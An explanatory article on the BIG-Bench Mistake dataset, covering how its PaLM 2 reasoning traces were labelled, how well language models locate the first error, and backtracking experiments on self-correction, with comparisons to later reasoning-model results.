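# BIG-Bench Mistake: testing whether language models can locate their own reasoning errors

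## What is in BIG-Bench Mistake, and how was it made?

BIG-Bench Mistake is a dataset for testing whether a language model can find errors in step-by-step reasoning. PaLM 2, a language model that Google released in 2023, wrote the dataset's 2,186 solutions to short reasoning problems. Each solution is labelled with the number of its first wrong step, or "no mistake" if it has none. Gladys Tyen, then an intern at Google Research, built the dataset with Hassan Mansoor, Victor Cărbune, Peter Chen and Tony Mak. They released it in November 2023 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits free reuse.

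A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. A trace is one chain of thought for one question, divided into numbered steps. Its error location is the number of the first wrong step, or "no mistake" if every step is correct. A model's location accuracy is the share of traces for which it gives the exact error location. The terms "right-answer trace" and "wrong-answer trace" refer only to the final answer, not to whether the steps before it contain a mistake.

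The dataset came out of a dispute about self-correction, meaning a model's revision of its own output, with or without outside feedback. Models could improve the style of a text by revising it, but Jie Huang and colleagues had reported in 2023 that revising reasoning often turned right answers into wrong ones. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2024) split self-correction, which most researchers had treated as a single process, into finding the mistake and correcting the output once the mistake is known. A failed attempt at self-correction does not show which step failed, since the answer is wrong whether the model missed its error or found it but could not repair it. Testing the steps separately requires reasoning traces with known error locations, which the dataset supplies.

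In November 2023, the paper was titled "LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them!" By August 2024, when it appeared in Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the words "given the error location" had replaced the exclamation mark. This narrower claim reflects the correction experiments, in which the model received the oracle location, meaning the error location from the dataset's labels rather than a model's prediction.

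### The five tasks

All five tasks are in English and come from BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests for language models. The questions in this table are simplified illustrations, not items from the dataset.

| Task | Illustrative question | Average steps per trace |
|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | Put "pear, fig, apple" in alphabetical order. | 11.7 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | Ann holds a red ball, Ben a blue one, Cal a green one. Ann and Ben swap, then Ben and Cal swap. Which ball does Cal hold? | 5.4 |
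| Logical deduction | Of three books on a shelf, the red one is left of the blue one and the green one is rightmost. Which is in the middle? | 8.3 |
| Multistep arithmetic | Work out ((−2 + 7 × 3) − (4 − 9)). | 5.0 |
| Dyck languages | Close the brackets still open in "( [ { }". | 24.5 |

(A Dyck language, in mathematics, is a set of strings whose brackets all match.)

The team chose such tasks mainly because their mistakes are unambiguous. For example, people can check whether a word is in the right place without judging whether an argument is persuasive. Tyen (2024), in *Can large language models identify and correct their mistakes?*, a post on Google's research blog, noted that most existing datasets for finding mistakes had stayed within mathematics because mistakes there are also unambiguous. The team therefore also wanted tasks outside mathematics. They wanted the errors to be simple,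 so that the dataset could serve as a first test before anyone relied on models to find errors in harder and more ambiguous work.

### How PaLM 2 wrote the traces

The team generated the traces with PaLM 2 Unicorn, a large model in the PaLM 2 family. They used 3-shot prompts, which give three worked examples before the question. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness in choosing each word, to 0, so the model always picked the most likely next word. The traces therefore record its default behaviour rather than the occasional unlucky sample.

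PaLM 2 wrote each trace one step at a time. A program appended "Thought 1:" to the prompt and called the model, which wrote until it produced a newline, the stop token that ended the call. The program then appended "Thought 2:" and called the model again, repeating the process until the phrase "the answer is" appeared. This gave every step a clear boundary and a number, both of which are needed to specify where an error occurs.

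The worked examples came from BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks with published chain-of-thought prompts. The team broke the reasoning into smaller steps, typically one sentence each, so that labels would be more precise, and numbered the steps. For logical deduction, they replaced a notation that used question marks for unplaced objects, because the original prompt used it inconsistently and annotators could not tell whether a given question mark was an error. For multistep arithmetic, they lengthened one example because equations vary in length in the original BIG-Bench task but not in BIG-Bench Hard.

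### How the labels were made

The paper's example is a word-sorting trace whose error location is 4. The first three Thoughts are sound, but in Thought 4 the model writes out an ordering of the words that omits "hypochlorite", which was on the list. The label would still be 4 if a later step put the word back and the final answer came out right, because the label marks the first mistake. A model that answers "5" or "no mistake" when asked about this trace scores nothing for it. Backtracking, the correction method that Tyen and colleagues tested, restarts from the labelled step. It keeps Thoughts 1 to 3, samples a different Thought 4 and generates the rest again.

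People labelled the traces for four of the tasks. The team drew 300 traces per task, 255 with wrong answers and 45 with right answers. They chose this 85 to 15 split because annotators' time was expensive and wrong-answer traces contain more mistakes to mark. The annotators had no special expertise. They saw the question, the trace and the correct answer, and were warned that a trace with a right answer might still contain errors. Clicking on a word highlighted it elsewhere in the question and trace, which made it easier to spot a missing word, such as "hypochlorite".

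Annotators judged the steps in order, and once they marked one as wrong, the interface disabled the buttons for all later steps. This spared them from judging steps that follow logically from an earlier error, which can't be clearly labelled right or wrong. At least three people labelled each trace, and the majority label became the final one.

To measure how well the annotators agreed, the team computed Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that compares the disagreement among annotators with the disagreement that chance would produce:

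$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same labels were assigned at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Social scientists commonly look for at least 0.8. The four tasks scored between 0.979 and 0.998, so the annotators' disagreement was at most about 2% of the disagreement expected from random labelling.

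Agreement this close is unusual, and it is largely due to the tasks. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), six annotators marked the first error in 18 solutions to very hard physics questions. Pairs of annotators agreed on whether a solution contained an error 86% of the time, but they named the same step only 43% of the time, or 64% if neighbouring steps counted as a match. Correcting these raw percentages for chance, as alpha does, would lower them. The biggest source of disagreement in that pilot was exploratory reasoning, where a model tries an approach and then drops it.

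The fifth task, Dyck languages, needed little human labour. The team labelled its 986 traces mostly by pattern matching, which works because a program can calculate which brackets are open after each symbol and compare the result with what the model wrote. Because the traces were easy to label, this became by far the largest task, with 45% of all the traces. A score pooled over the whole dataset therefore depends heavily on bracket matching, so separate scores for each task are more informative.

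### Right answers with wrong steps, and the reverse

A trace's final answer does not always show whether its reasoning contains a mistake. Each of the four tasks with 300 traces has 255 wrong answers, but none has exactly 255 traces with a marked mistake.

| Task | Wrong-answer traces | Right-answer traces | Traces with a marked mistake | Traces labelled "no mistake" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 255 | 45 | 266 | 34 |
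| Tracking shuffled objects | 255 | 45 | 260 | 40 |
| Logical deduction | 255 | 45 | 294 | 6 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 255 | 45 | 238 | 62 |

Logical deduction is the extreme case. Even if all 255 wrong-answer traces contain a mistake, another 39 traces with mistakes remain, so at least 39 of the 45 right answers come from traces with a mistake. The same subtraction gives at least 11 such traces in word sorting and at least 5 in tracking shuffled objects. PaLM 2 almost never reasoned soundly in logical deduction, so grading only its final answers would overstate how well it reasoned.

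Models also reach right answers through flawed reasoning outside toy problems. Yeadon and colleagues labelled 237 physics solutions by three frontier models of 2026 and found a reasoning error in 24 of the 154 with right answers. That is about 16%, far below the rate in logical deduction, but these models were much stronger.

Multistep arithmetic goes the other way. It has 62 traces labelled "no mistake" and only 45 right answers, so at least 17 traces reach a wrong answer without any step that the annotators marked as wrong. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs can Find Mathematical Reasoning Mistakes by Pedagogical Chain-of-Thought*, who used the same 300 traces to test a prompting method, also count 62 without a mistake, among 1,506 steps in all. The count does not fit Tyen's blog post, which says of the wrong-answer traces that "there is definitely a mistake" in them. (Further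 down, the same post allows that answer and reasoning can come apart in either direction.)

It is not known why the 17 arithmetic traces labelled "no mistake" end in a wrong answer. During annotation, the team discovered that the first step in the BIG-Bench Hard arithmetic examples was incorrect and that PaLM 2 had copied it into all 300 traces. The team removed the step before the annotators saw any of the traces. Had it stayed, every trace would have had an error location of 1, and none could have been labelled "no mistake". The faulty step may have misled the model in some traces and not in others, but its presence alone cannot explain the 17 wrong answers, because it was also in the 45 traces that reached the right answer. The team does not link the step to the 17 in its account of the removal. For these traces, "no mistake" is best read as "no mistake that the annotators marked".

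### Limits of the dataset

Tyen and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks are artificial and unlike real applications, which they accepted in order to get unambiguous labels. A strong model can also skip the trace and solve the puzzle itself, and this problem has grown with time. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) still uses BIG-Bench Mistake as one of its two tests of error detection. It tests reasoning models, which developers train, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. When asked to find the error, the strong ones often solved the problem instead, so the researchers had to add an instruction to identify incorrect steps only.

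The authors also acknowledge that the sample is skewed. A program that calls every answer wrong would be correct on about 85% of the traces in each of the four human-labelled tasks, so a high score for judging whether answers are wrong can mean very little. The skew matters most where sound traces are scarce. In logical deduction there are only six, so changing the verdict on one of them moves a model's estimated false-alarm rate by 17 percentage points.

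Every trace comes from PaLM 2, run at one temperature and prompted with the same few examples per task. The errors are ones the model really made, which is better than errors planted by hand, but another model might make different errors in different places.

### PRM800K and the earlier step labels

Marking the first error was an established practice by 2023. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), annotators marked the first major mistake in solutions to grade-school problems. "Major mistake" covered steps with false information and steps a solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. After cleaning, the training data contained 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels.

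The closest predecessor is PRM800K, which OpenAI released in May 2023. Tyen and colleagues believed it was the only other public dataset of marked mistakes in language models' output. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes the dataset, which has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems. The researchers built it to train a step-level verifier, a model that judges each step of a trace as right or wrong. Such a model is also called a process reward model (PRM) when its scores serve as rewards.

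PRM800K has about 34 times as many solutions as BIG-Bench Mistake, and its labels allow for doubt. Annotators could mark a step positive, negative or neutral, with neutral covering steps that were subtly misleading, or valid but unhelpful. Annotators for BIG-Bench Mistake could only mark a step right or wrong, which works when steps are easy to judge, such as those in sorting a list.

Both datasets over-represent wrong answers, for different reasons. Lightman and colleagues selected solutions that their best verifier at the time rated highly despite a wrong final answer. Each one exposed an error in the verifier, and labelling it helped train the next version. Tyen and colleagues used a fixed quota of wrong answers and did not select for difficulty.

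The solutions also come from different kinds of model. OpenAI used a version of GPT-4 that was trained further on about 1.5 billion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical text, then trained to write its solutions one step per line. PaLM 2 Unicorn had no special training for the five tasks and was given three examples in a prompt, which is closer to how most people use a language model.

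## Can language models find the first mistake?

In 2023, language models mostly could not find the first mistake. Tyen and colleagues tested five models, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-4, gave the exact error location for an average of 52.87% of traces. When other researchers reran the five tasks in 2026, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 averaged about 84%. Prompting accounts for part of that gap. Word sorting is still hard, and nobody has established why.

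### Three ways to ask

The other four models were GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo from OpenAI, and Gemini Pro and PaLM 2 Unicorn from Google. PaLM 2 was checking traces it had generated, so Tyen and colleagues expected its results to be biased. Every model received the same three worked examples and ran at temperature 0.

In whole-trace prompting, the model reads the full trace and replies with a step number, or "No" if it finds no mistake. This takes one call and about one token of output.

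Step prompting calls the model once per step. Each prompt contains the trace up to and including that step, and the model answers yes or no to whether the step is correct. The prompt does not include the model's answers for earlier steps. The predicted error location is the first step the model labels incorrect, or "no mistake" if it labels none incorrect.

The most expensive method is step prompting with reasoning, in which the model writes out a check of each step before giving its verdict. An average Dyck trace requires about 25 calls, each producing several sentences. Because of cost and usage limits, the team did not run GPT-4-Turbo with this method and ran Gemini Pro only on whole traces.

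Exact-match scoring is strict, but it suits the purpose: a correction that restarts one step too late keeps the mistake.

### The scores in 2023

The table shows location accuracy in per cent. The second column gives the score for always answering "no mistake", which equals the share of traces with that label.

| Task | Always "no mistake" | GPT-3.5-Turbo, whole trace | GPT-4, whole trace | GPT-4, each step | GPT-4, each step with reasoning |
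|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 11.3 | 11.3 | 35.0 | 44.3 | 34.0 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 13.3 | 10.1 | 62.3 | 65.3 | 90.7 |
| Logical deduction | 2.0 | 2.0 | 40.7 | 67.7 | 10.3 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 20.7 | 20.0 | 44.0 | 42.7 | 41.0 |
| Dyck languages | 7.9 | 8.8 | 17.1 | 44.3 | 41.0 |
| Average | 11.1 | 10.4 | 39.8 | 52.9 | 43.4 |

The average gives each task equal weight. For Dyck languages, the team used a sample of 592 traces, about 85% of which had wrong answers, as in the other tasks. They cut the sample to 300 for GPT-4's two step-by-step runs.

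GPT-3.5-Turbo scored slightly lower on average than the program that never reads the trace. Tyen and colleagues also scored traces with and without mistakes separately, which shows why. In word sorting, logical deduction and arithmetic, GPT-3.5-Turbo accepted nearly all the traces without mistakes but located none of the 798 mistakes. In word sorting, PaLM 2 accepted all 34 traces without mistakes and located one of the 266 mistakes.

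With whole-trace prompting, GPT-4 located 28% of the mistakes in word sorting and 59% of those in tracking shuffled objects. These results are poor for tasks on which annotators without special expertise almost always agreed.

### Why more calls raise false alarms

On Dyck languages, the prompting methods that made GPT-4 better at locating mistakes also made it less accurate on traces without one. On traces without a mistake, its accuracy fell from 98% with whole-trace prompting to 79% with step prompting, and to 14% when it also wrote out its reasoning. On traces with a mistake, accuracy rose from 7% to 41% and then 44%.

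Tyen and colleagues suggest that this comes from the number of outputs. If each call has some chance of reporting a mistake, then more calls give the model more chances to report one that is not there. Suppose that a model wrongly rejects a correct step with probability $p$, independently each time. It passes a sound trace of $n$ steps with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

When $p$ is 5%, a sound five-step trace passes 77% of the time, but one with 25 steps passes only 28% of the time. For Dyck traces of average length, GPT-4's 79% corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 1% per step, and its 14% to about 8%. (These are rough figures, since a model's errors on neighbouring steps are unlikely to be independent.)

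The dataset contains so few sound traces that its overall scores hide much of this weakness. If half the Dyck traces were sound, and GPT-4's accuracy on sound and flawed traces stayed the same, it would score about 53% with whole-trace prompting, 60% with step prompting and 29% with written reasoning. Written reasoning would then trail whole-trace prompting by 24 points, instead of leading by 24 as it does on the actual dataset. Anyone choosing a method for real use would need to know how often the model being checked makes mistakes.

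### Can the same prompts tell right answers from wrong ones?

Tyen and colleagues tested whether models could decide if an answer was right by looking for mistakes in the reasoning, as a person checking a proof does. They counted any reported mistake, wherever it was, as a prediction that the final answer was wrong, and "no mistake" as a prediction that it was right.

They scored the predictions with F1, which combines precision (the share of predictions of a label that are correct) and recall (the share of the cases with that label that the model finds):

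$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

They calculated F1 for each label and averaged the two, weighted by how often each label occurs. With 255 wrong answers and 45 right ones, a program that calls every answer wrong has a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 1 on wrong answers, which gives an F1 of 0.919. On right answers its F1 is 0, because it never predicts one. The weighted average is

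$$0.85 \times 0.919 + 0.15 \times 0 = 0.78$$

or 78 on the paper's scale of 0 to 100.

GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo beat this baseline in 16 of their 25 results, while the other three models beat it in only 3 of 35. Tyen and colleagues conclude that prompting for mistakes is probably a poor way to judge answers. That seems right for the weaker models but a little too negative for the GPT-4 models. In word sorting, GPT-4-Turbo's whole-trace F1 was 87.7, but its location accuracy was only 36.3%. It often detected that a trace contained a mistake without locating it.

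In logical deduction, the test also penalizes models for correctly reporting mistakes in traces that reach the right answer, and most of those traces contain a mistake. A model that located every mistake would score at most about 82, below GPT-4-Turbo's 86.5.

Another result in logical deduction does not fit the false-alarm explanation. When GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning, its location accuracy dropped from 67.7% to 10.3% and its F1 was only 24. With an F1 that low, GPT-4 must have reported a mistake in fewer than a fifth of the wrong-answer traces, whereas extra false alarms would have made it report mistakes in more of them. PaLM 2's F1 with this method was even lower, at 21. Tyen and colleagues do not explain the drop.

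### What changed with reasoning models

By early 2025, the best models had near-perfect scores on many BIG-Bench Hard tasks. BIG-Bench Extra Hard, released that year, replaced each task with a harder one that tests a similar skill. For Dyck languages, the harder task was to find the first mistake in traces from BIG-Bench Mistake. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, scored 8.0%. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 scored 56.0%, and OpenAI's o3-mini, also a reasoning model, scored 55.0% at its high reasoning-effort setting. The benchmark also reused some word-sorting traces, but its word-sorting score combines error-finding with a second subtask, so it cannot be compared with the 2023 results.

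When models failed to find the first mistake on the Dyck task, they usually named a later step. This is likely because each step lists the brackets still open, so one wrong list tends to make the following lists wrong too, and a checker that misses the original error can still detect its effects in many later steps. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a test built on the work of tool-using agents, found a similar gap in Gemini 3 Flash, a newer model, which judged 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error only 65.8% of the time.

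Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) reran all five tasks in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*. This table shows some of the location accuracies they reported, in per cent, with GPT-4's whole-trace scores from 2023 for comparison.

| Task | GPT-4 | Qwen3-30B Instruct | Qwen3-30B Thinking | gpt-oss-120b | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 35.0 | 2.8 | 50.8 | 50.7 | 64.3 |
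| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Logical deduction | 40.7 | 57.2 | 76.8 | 78.3 | 82.7 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0 | 76.0 | 76.4 | 90.7 | 91.0 |
| Dyck languages | 17.1 | 15.2 | 38.1 | 73.5 | 88.7 |
| Average | 39.8 | 46.8 | 65.2 | 77.0 | 83.7 |

Alibaba's two Qwen3 models are the same size, but only the Thinking version is a reasoning model, so comparing them helps separate the effect of reasoning training from that of general progress. The Thinking version did much better than the Instruct version in word sorting, Dyck languages and logical deduction. In tracking and arithmetic, the two scored almost the same, and both were well above GPT-4's whole-trace scores, so newer models had improved on those tasks even without long reasoning.

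Models trained to reason did not always score well either. R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which learned to reason from DeepSeek R1's outputs, scored 25.0% on logical deduction, well below GPT-4. Llama-Nemotron-8B, a smaller reasoning model, scored 1.4% on word sorting.

The comparison with GPT-4 is less exact than the table suggests, because GPT-4 was given three worked examples and the reasoning models were given none (zero-shot). This probably did not favour the reasoning models, which had to work out what counts as a mistake from the instructions alone, but von Recum and colleagues did not test both groups under both conditions.

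The choice of prompting method matters more. Whole-trace prompting was GPT-4's weakest method on average, and o3's lead shrinks from 44 points to 31 if we use GPT-4's step-prompting scores instead. In tracking shuffled objects, GPT-4 scored 90.7% in 2023 when it wrote out its reasoning for each step, close to o3's 92.0%. On that task, at least, an older model with the right prompt could do much of what reasoning models do by default.

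The scores show that reasoning models are good at checking another model's work on puzzles that they can often solve themselves. Von Recum and colleagues take the scores as a sign that these models can identify their own errors, but the experiment does not quite test that, because PaLM 2 wrote every trace.

### How much depends on the prompt?

Another experiment on the Dyck traces changed only the model's prompt, not its weights. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026) used the BIG-Bench Extra Hard version of the task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that can reason before it answers. They used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to write prompts for Flash. The reward was Flash's accuracy, and the smaller model also received written critiques of Flash's wrong answers.

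Accuracy rose from 63.33% to 91.25%. The test set had fewer than 50 items, so each item counted for more than two percentage points and the 95% confidence intervals were wide, at about ±13 points for the first figure and ±6 for the second. The improvement is still too large to attribute to chance. GEPA, an earlier method that improves prompts by trial and selection, reached 79.16% from the same starting prompt.

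The starting prompt already explained how to track open brackets with a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. It also asked the model to simulate the process and compare the result with each Thought. The final prompt required the model to take every character from the original input rather than the trace, keep its own stack, and stop at the first Thought that didn't match the input or that stack. Sayana and colleagues credit most of the gain to telling the model not to trust the trace. With the starting prompt, the model could follow a Thought that processed a character not in the input.

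The final prompt also included a note that the first two Thoughts are usually set-up, so the Nth character normally belongs to Thought N+2. Judging from the prompt's wording, this may also have helped, because exact-match scoring gives no credit to a model that identifies the right bracket but miscounts the Thoughts.

*Streamlined Reflective Evolution for Task-Adaptive Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026) used a different prompt optimiser with a Qwen model and produced much the same instruction. Its prompt also requires the model to redo the stack operations character by character against the input.

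Flash's weights did not change, so its first score understated what it could do. Similarly, the 2023 scores measure only how those models did with three particular prompting methods. GPT-4 might have done better on Dyck languages with a prompt like the final one, or it might have lost track of the stack.

But a good prompt does not help every model equally. The prompts tuned for Flash raised the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro's score only from 72.5% to 80.0%, and Flash-Lite's from 42.5% to 47.5%. Sayana and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain level of reasoning ability to carry out the procedure.

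Part of the gain also came from the prompt, which gave Flash an exact procedure for finding the mistake, refined with the help of labelled examples. Flash only had to carry it out. A simple program can do the same job, and one produced most of the Dyck labels. No such procedure exists for an argument in ordinary prose, so the 28-point gain may be weak evidence of how well Flash would find errors there.

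### The mistakes that models still miss

Scores in arithmetic seem to have hit a ceiling. Six of the reasoning models that von Recum and colleagues tested scored between 90.3% and 91.4%, although the same six ranged from 50.7% to 88.7% on Dyck languages. Errors in the arithmetic labels are an obvious possible explanation for why models of such different strength score nearly the same.

Some of the labels may be wrong, though this is an inference, since no audit of them appears to have been published. At least 17 arithmetic traces, 5.7% of the task, have a wrong final answer but the label "no mistake". A model that finds a real error in one of them is marked wrong. o3's accuracy of 91.0% amounts to 27 misses, and these traces could account for more than half of them. The annotators' close agreement does not rule out wrong labels, because people who follow the same guidelines can agree on the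 same wrong label. It would be easy to check whether the six models fail on the same traces, and whether these 17 are among them.

Gemini's 91.25% on Dyck languages is probably not the same ceiling, although it looks like it. The test is so small that the shortfall is about four items.

The low scores on word sorting are harder to explain. Length cannot be the main reason, since Dyck traces are twice as long and o3 does much better on them. Models and annotators may disagree about what counts as a mistake. A model given no examples might reasonably treat the missing "hypochlorite" in Thought 4 as a harmless shortcut, since Thought 5 puts the word back. GPT-4-Turbo's high F1 and low location accuracy in 2023 are consistent with such a disagreement. But they are equally consistent with a real weakness in locating errors, and GPT-4 scored no higher than 44.3% even with three examples.

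Some models clearly get word sorting wrong, regardless of how accurate the labels are. Qwen3-30B Instruct scored 2.8%, about a quarter of what it would have scored by always answering "no mistake", so it must have reported errors in most of the traces that had none.

Much stronger models have come out since OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. None of them appears to have a published score on all five tasks, so it is unknown whether they still do poorly on word sorting.

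## Can a model fix its reasoning once it is told where the error is?

Knowing where an error is helps a model fix it, but the model often still fails. When a program restarted PaLM 2 just before its first mistake, the model corrected 44% of its wrong answers in tracking shuffled objects, but only 18% in arithmetic and Dyck languages. Restarting from a random step worked much less well. Tyen and colleagues concluded that finding mistakes was the main bottleneck in self-correction, but their results support this only on some tasks.

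### Self-correction without outside help

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models could improve their own answers. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, then used the review to answer again, for up to two rounds. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that require several facts).

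Earlier researchers had reported large gains from self-correction loops. But in two of the best-known methods, Reflexion and RCI, a program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the loop when they matched. The model therefore revised only wrong answers, so the loop could not lower its accuracy. Huang and colleagues ran the loop with and without the correct answers. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

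| Model and test | First answer | Loop stops at the right answer | Two rounds without the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Without the correct answers, accuracy fell in every test where it had risen with them. Some of the losses are small, and GPT-4 answered only 100 or 200 questions per test. Other wordings of the review prompt did not help GPT-4-Turbo or Llama-2 either. The wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look relevant, and Huang and colleagues suggest that asking a model to review its answer pushes it towards another option.

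They also tested a method in which copies of GPT-3.5 debate one another. With nine responses per question, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%. Gains from a method that uses extra model calls may therefore come from the extra attempts, so the method should be compared with plain repeated sampling.

Huang and colleagues traced the failures to models' inability to judge whether their reasoning was correct. Tyen and colleagues designed backtracking to test whether a model can fix an error once a program gives it the location.

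### How backtracking works

PaLM 2 Unicorn corrected the traces it had written itself. For each trace, the procedure was:

1. Look up the oracle location. If the label is "no mistake", leave the trace alone.
2. Otherwise, keep the steps before the error and delete the rest.
3. Sample the next step again at temperature 1 instead of 0. The new step often came out identical to the old one, so the team drew eight samples at once and took one that differed.
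4. Generate the remaining steps at temperature 0.

The model receives the prompt that produced the original trace, followed by the steps before the error. This input does not mention a mistake or include the faulty step. Only the program that prompts the model uses the error location.

For comparison, the team repeated the procedure with a randomly chosen error location for each trace. The random choice could also be "no mistake", which left the trace unchanged.

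### What backtracking fixed and what it broke

The table gives the results in per cent. "Fixed" is the share of wrong-answer traces that became right, and "lost" is the share of right-answer traces that became wrong. The last column, calculated from the oracle results, is the accuracy above which backtracking does more harm than good.

| Task | Fixed, oracle | Lost, oracle | Fixed, random | Lost, random | Break-even accuracy, oracle |
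|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.53 | 11.11 | 11.76 | 15.56 | 68 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.92 | 6.67 | 20.39 | 6.67 | 87 |
| Logical deduction | 36.86 | 11.43 | 21.57 | 13.33 | 76 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18.04 | 0.00 | 10.59 | 8.89 | 100 |
| Dyck languages | 18.06 | 6.82 | 5.16 | 15.91 | 73 |

The model fixed between 1.7 and 3.5 times as many answers when given the true (oracle) location of the error as when given a random one. The ratio was highest for Dyck languages, which has the longest traces, so a randomly chosen step seldom contains the error. Random locations work better in short traces because they match the error more often.

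The losses are much less certain than the gains because each comes from only a few traces. The 6.67% loss in tracking is three traces out of 45, and the 11.11% loss in word sorting is five out of 45. In Dyck languages, the loss is six of the 88 traces that had right answers. The 11.43% loss in logical deduction equals four traces out of 35. No whole number of traces out of 45 gives that percentage, and the paper does not explain the difference.

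Oracle locations also protect right answers, however well the model corrects errors. Backtracking leaves traces without mistakes unchanged, so it can spoil a right answer only if the trace contains a mistake. In arithmetic, there may be no right-answer traces with mistakes. At least 17 wrong-answer traces are labelled "no mistake", and if there are exactly 17, the other 45 traces with that label make up the full set of right-answer traces. Backtracking would then have changed none of them, and the loss of zero would be automatic.

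### When does backtracking stop helping?

Whether backtracking pays depends on how often the model was right to begin with. Let $p$ be its original accuracy, $g$ the share of wrong answers fixed and $l$ the share of right answers lost. Then

$$\text{new accuracy} = p(1-l) + (1-p)g$$

In tracking, a model that starts at 50% would rise to

$$0.5 \times 0.9333 + 0.5 \times 0.4392 = 0.686$$

or 68.6%. One that starts at 99% would fall to 92.8%, because it has many right answers to lose and few wrong ones to fix. The two effects cancel when $pl = (1-p)g$, which gives the break-even accuracy:

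$$p^* = \frac{g}{g+l}$$

For tracking, the break-even accuracy is 0.4392 / (0.4392 + 0.0667), or about 87%. For Dyck languages with random locations, it is only 24%, so random backtracking would lower the accuracy of almost any useful model.

These thresholds are rough. For tracking, three losses out of 45 give a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 18% for the loss rate, so the break-even accuracy could be anywhere from 71% to 97%.

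The formula also assumes that $g$ and $l$ stay the same as accuracy changes, which is unlikely. A model that is right 99% of the time probably writes few flawed traces with right answers, so oracle backtracking would put few of its answers at risk. The drop to 92.8% is therefore a poor prediction for such a model. But the errors of strong models may be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested models on 500 of the harder GSM8K problems. When asked to check their wrong solutions, GPT-3.5 corrected 27% of its 168 errors, while DeepSeek-Chat, a much more accurate model, corrected 17% of its 30. That difference could be chance, because DeepSeek-Chat made so few errors.

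### Was finding errors the main bottleneck?

The comparison with random locations is good evidence that PaLM 2 could do better from the right starting point, but weaker evidence that it could correct mistakes. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, call the result "perhaps unsurprising", because continuing from a correct prefix takes only the abilities the model used the first time. That objection seems right. PaLM 2 did not have to understand what was wrong with the old step, because the program removed it and made sure that the replacement was different. A model that does well under these conditions might still fail to repair a flaw that a reader pointed out.

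Tyen and colleagues also did not compare backtracking with a fresh attempt at the whole problem at temperature 1, so some of the gain may come from having a second try, as it did in the debate experiments. The random restarts partly control for this, but many of them kept the original mistake, which a fresh attempt would discard.

Even when PaLM 2 was told where its first mistake was, most of its wrong answers stayed wrong on every task, from 56% in tracking to 82% in arithmetic and Dyck languages. If finding the error had been the only serious obstacle, knowing its exact location should have let the model fix most of them. These figures understate how much this information can help, because the team ran only one round of correction. PaLM 2 may have corrected the first mistake and then made another, which a second round could have caught.

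We can use the paper's results for a rough test of whether finding or fixing mistakes limited PaLM 2 more, by comparing the share of mistakes it located with the share of wrong answers it fixed when given the oracle location. With whole-trace prompting, PaLM 2 located at most 6% of the mistakes on any task, so finding was clearly the weaker step. With the best of the three prompting methods for each task, finding was still weaker in word sorting, where PaLM 2 located 11% of mistakes and fixed 24% of wrong answers. The two shares were almost equal in logical deduction (both 37%) and Dyck languages (both 18%). Fixing was the weaker step in tracking, where PaLM 2 located 57% of mistakes and fixed 44% of wrong answers, and in arithmetic, where it located 22% and fixed 18%.

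This comparison favors PaLM 2's error-finding because it picks the best prompt in hindsight, and some of those prompts caused many false alarms. In a real system, false alarms would put correct answers at risk. Even so, the results support a more modest claim than Tyen and colleagues made. Finding errors was a serious bottleneck, and on several tasks fixing them was about as serious.

### Knowing that an answer is wrong and knowing where

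A model given an oracle location learns both that its trace contains a mistake and where the mistake is. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) tests the effects of these two pieces of information separately. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, its own wrong solutions to problems from MATH and allowed it three tries to correct each one. It corrected 16.9% when they told it only that the answer was wrong, and 20.3% when they also marked the faulty passages.

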